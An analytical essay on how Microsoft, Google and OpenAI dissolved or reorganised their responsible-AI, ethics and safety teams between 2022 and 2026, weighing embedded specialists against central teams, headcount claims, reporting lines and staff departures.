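| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission and keeping operations consistent with it | 7 | Reported February 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Other teams |

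### The case for embedding, and what it leaves out

Companies that move ethics staff into product groups argue that specialists there hear about a problem while it is still easy to fix. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes a related point about OpenAI, that a central team may file warnings that no one acts on. The people who write the assessments may also know the models less well than the engineers do.

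Companies also argue that losing one team matters little if the total number of people doing such work is growing. When Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, it said that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for its AI principles, both in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. In May 2023, Natasha Crampton, who ran that office, said that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft, 129 of them full-time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. A year later, Microsoft reported a total of more than 400 in its first transparency report on responsible AI.

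The growth may well be real, but the total is hard to interpret because it depends on how the company counts people with other duties. If the 220 or so part-timers spent one day a week on responsible AI, they did the work of 44 full-time staff, and Microsoft had the equivalent of about 173 people. If they spent half their time on it, the equivalent was about 240. A company could replace a central team of 30 with 60 engineers who each spend one day a week on ethics, and report that it had doubled the number of people involved, although the hours had fallen by more than half.

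The six-year comparison also favors Microsoft because it starts in 2017, before the company had an Office of Responsible AI. The increase is weak evidence of what happened in the months when Microsoft was shrinking the Ethics and Society team. A company-wide total can also hide the loss of a small team with unusual skills. The seven people who remained at the end equalled 2% of 350, so if Microsoft had replaced them with seven policy lawyers, the total would have stayed the same even though nobody was doing the old team's job.

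Critics of embedding responsible-AI specialists in product teams worry most about independence, because an embedded specialist may report to the manager who wants to launch. A specialist in a separate team can still lose an argument with that manager, but the manager doesn't write their performance review.

A product group also sees only its own product. When a company puts the same language model into a search engine, a word processor and an email program, one group may fix a fault that another repeats. A problem that looks minor in each product may be serious across all of them. Someone has to compare the products, and a specialist assigned to one of them has neither the time nor the standing to do it.

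Companies can lose institutional memory too. People who have reviewed products together for several years remember why they refused something and what happened when they allowed it. Written guidelines preserve some of this, but not which engineer to call. The interview studies found that ethics workers relied heavily on such contacts.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a company could place most of its specialists in product groups and also keep a central team that shares findings across those groups and can raise objections with senior executives. Microsoft had a similar arrangement for five months.

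### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

The Office of Responsible AI wrote the rules and principles for Microsoft's AI work, and the Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers use them. A former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team explained this to them and wrote rules "in areas where there were none". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* is the main account of the team's closure.

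The team had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They invented a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them while they could still change the product. Microsoft put the game online as part of a larger "responsible innovation toolkit". By 2022 the team was also looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to use OpenAI's technology throughout its products. An embedded specialist is badly placed to make that kind of comparison across products.

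One result was a memo about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E to generate images from text. The team had found that prompts with only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. The team warned that this could damage artists' livelihoods, and that their complaints could damage Microsoft's brand. It also objected to OpenAI's terms of service, which gave users full ownership of images that might closely copy someone else's work. It suggested that Microsoft block prompts naming living artists and set up a marketplace to sell an artist's work to people who searched for the artist's name.

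Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have made other changes. A year later, OpenAI designed the next version of DALL-E to refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist. This safeguard is much like the memo's first suggestion but has no known connection to the memo.

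Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in the month the tool launched. In a recorded meeting, John Montgomery, the corporate vice-president of AI, said the pressure from the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", so much of the team would move elsewhere. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about the company's effects on society, which were "significant". He refused, saying "the pressures remain the same" and the employee could probably be glad not to see what he saw.

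Montgomery also told the meeting that the team was not going away but "evolving toward putting more of the energy within the individual product teams". He may have believed this, since people who work beside engineers can approve things faster. But he presented the change as a response to pressure to ship, and nothing in the published parts of the recording suggests that anyone had compared how many harms a central team and embedded staff would catch. His explanation is better evidence of the motive than Microsoft's later statement to the press, because he was a senior manager speaking to his own staff at the time.

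Most of the team transferred within Microsoft, so the October change was a real reorganisation in terms of jobs. Those who remained on the central team said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023, Montgomery called them to an online meeting for a "business critical update" and told them that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

The embedding argument does not explain the March closure. Microsoft could have moved the last seven people closer to its products, as it had moved their colleagues, but it laid them off. They were among 10,000 employees laid off in that round, and a company making cuts on that scale may not have given much thought to any one group of seven. Saving even 30 salaries can hardly have mattered to Microsoft, which had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.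 With that much revenue at stake, a few weeks' delay to a product would matter.

Current and former employees said the closure left no dedicated team to connect the company's principles with product design. They had reason to value their own work, and Microsoft still had three groups working on responsible AI. The transferred staff may have done the same job, and done it better, in their new product teams. If they did not, Microsoft lost the people who explained how to follow its rules, while keeping the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote them. That would be decoupling as Meyer and Rowan described it, and it could have happened even if no one in that office did their job badly.

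### Reporting lines at Google and OpenAI

When Google split its Responsible Innovation team in 2024, it moved most of the staff to trust and safety, which was part of the global affairs division, rather than into product groups. Google was still reviewing contracts under its AI Principles in 2026, but it had loosened the principles in the meantime. It has published little that would show whether the staff in trust and safety refuse as many projects as were refused under the old team's process.

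In August 2026 Google prepared to move another team into the same division from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops its most advanced models. The "AI responsibility" team, which had about 90 people, tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect people psychologically. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report based on an internal email and message-board discussions, says that some members feared losing access to the work of those developing Gemini, Google's main AI model. They worried that without this access they might not know which questions to ask. Several requested transfers to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused.

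Google defended the move by saying that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their influence on models and products. Microsoft had argued nearly the opposite in 2022, when it broke up a central team to place its members nearer to the products. Google moved specialists away from developers to bring them nearer to one another. Either arrangement could suit a particular kind of work, but a general belief in embedding specialists in product teams cannot justify both. Staff at each company objected to losing the advantage their old arrangement gave them.

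Global affairs, the team's new division, handles Google's lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports internal concern that the team would become less independent and less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. A division that has to persuade governments to trust Google's products has a reason to dislike alarming test results about them. However, its managers have no deadline for releasing a model, and they may hear sooner than a laboratory would about a risk that regulators will not accept.

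In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that it was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

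Critics can reasonably object that one executive now has to weigh progress on a model against doubts about its safety. But the reorganised teams still won some of these arguments. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models that September and then delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained publicly that the model had fallen short. These decisions are better evidence of how the arrangement works than an organisation chart, but they do not prove that it would work under less pressure, because the pressure on OpenAI was unusually strong after the Hugging Face attack.

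In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. In a correction, Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) said the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web noted on 18 August that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

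The two sides seem to agree on most of the facts. Different senior people were responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity, and Scandinaro had moved to studying AI systems that could improve themselves. According to OpenAI, the leads for all three subjects reported to Jain. The two sides still disagree about whether specialists with separate subjects and no head of their own make up a team. That matters less than whether one person reads all their findings before a launch, which Jain could do, by OpenAI's account.

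### AGI Readiness and work that no product needs

Embedding responsible-AI staff in product groups makes most sense for work those groups could use, such as testing a chatbot for bias. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. It was particularly concerned that a few companies, possibly including OpenAI, might come to control a disproportionate share of AI's capabilities. Product groups don't need to solve that problem to ship their products.

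Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified about its closure when Musk's lawyers called her in May 2026. She said OpenAI let members look for other jobs inside the company, but she left because she did not see one that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do. According to The Mendocino Voice, she told the court that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did such work. She had also watched the company shift its focus from research toward commercial products.

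OpenAI's side cross-examined Campbell and asked whether developing AI required huge amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The exchange helped OpenAI explain why it needed commercial partners, but it did not cover whether anyone had taken over her team's research.

Campbell's evidence is firsthand and fits her farewell note. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that she wrote that, after Brundage's departure and the end of the team, she could pursue safe and beneficial AGI "more effectively externally". But she was no longer at the company to see what happened to the work, and a job that did not suit her might still have covered part of it.

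Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, gave a different account at the same trial. He said about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, and that other teams were doing some of the research that AGI Readiness and Superalignment had done. According to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), he described the Preparedness team, an alignment team, a safety systems team that works on guardrails and evaluations, a model policy team that writes the rules for model behavior, and other teams that carry out investigations.

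These are substantial groups, and several do work that matters more to users than anything AGI Readiness did. But as Kolter described them, they all deal mainly with OpenAI's models and how people use them. None is clearly responsible for asking whether governments are prepared for AGI or whether too few companies control it, so "some" of the research may be an accurate description. Brundage did write that the economic researchers from his team would work under OpenAI's chief economist.

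Brundage thought that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. If he was right about them, they closed the team while agreeing that its subject needed more work. They may still have thought the subject important, since some of this research may be easier to do outside a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage went on to work on AI policy from outside, but OpenAI lost an internal critic, and outsiders cannot see its unpublished plans or speak in its meetings.

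The Mission Alignment team is a weaker example of lost safety work because, despite its name, it did not mainly research how to align models. According to Data Phoenix, the team explained OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and helped keep the company's operations consistent with that mission. The second task amounts to looking for gaps between the company's stated mission and its practice. OpenAI said the team's seven employees would do similar work elsewhere, but staff scattered across several teams would find it hard to judge whether the whole company was keeping to its mission.

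### Authority, publications and departures

None of the six teams is known to have had the power to stop a launch by itself. Google's team came closest, because it made the first assessment in a process that could end with senior executives refusing a project. Microsoft's team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, but the product launched anyway. The companies therefore mostly lost advice when they closed these teams, and the effect on products depends on how often managers had been taking it. If the teams were for show, closing them did limited damage, and any argument that the closures were a serious loss has to explain how the teams influenced products without formal authority.

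The game Judgment Call is one plausible explanation. A designer who has played it may notice a problem early and fix it without contacting an ethics team, so the benefit would not appear in a list of refused projects. The benefit would also fade slowly after the team closed, as designers left and nobody trained their replacements.

Publications are a poor substitute for that kind of evidence. Microsoft published a good deal about responsible AI after 2023, including its transparency reports, but a report that describes a company's policies to outsiders serves a different purpose from a game that helps a designer think. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained to Fortune (2024) that the company's lobbying wing influenced what was considered appropriate to publish. If he was right, a team's published output could fall while its research continued, or stay high because the team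 had switched to less contentious subjects.

Departures from safety posts cannot on their own show that a company is neglecting safety when the people responsible for revenue are leaving at the same time, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. By mid-August, Heidecke, the ethics lead Chloé Bakalar and the former safety team leader Sandhini Agarwal had all left within about two months. Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, had also left, roughly half a year after he became chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer were leaving too, as the company reorganised before an expected sale of shares. One person familiar with the changes called them a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders.

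In 2024, before OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, Kokotajlo told Fortune that people who mainly thought about AGI safety and preparedness were being "increasingly marginalized". Campbell and Brundage left as the team closed. A company can report 200 safety staff and still lose most of the people who worked on a particular question. Those departures matter more than the total if nobody else takes up the question.

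Achiam's later career is visible because he had a prominent title, but much less is known about the ordinary members of these teams. Few outsiders have tried to trace the 20 or so people who left Microsoft's Ethics and Society team in October 2022, the members of Meta's two teams, or the Google reviewers who went to trust and safety. The companies decide whom to count as safety staff, and they do not appear to have published what these people did in their new jobs. A former ethics specialist in Meta's generative AI group might have spent the next year testing models for bias or writing code for a new feature, and Meta could have described either as supporting responsible AI.
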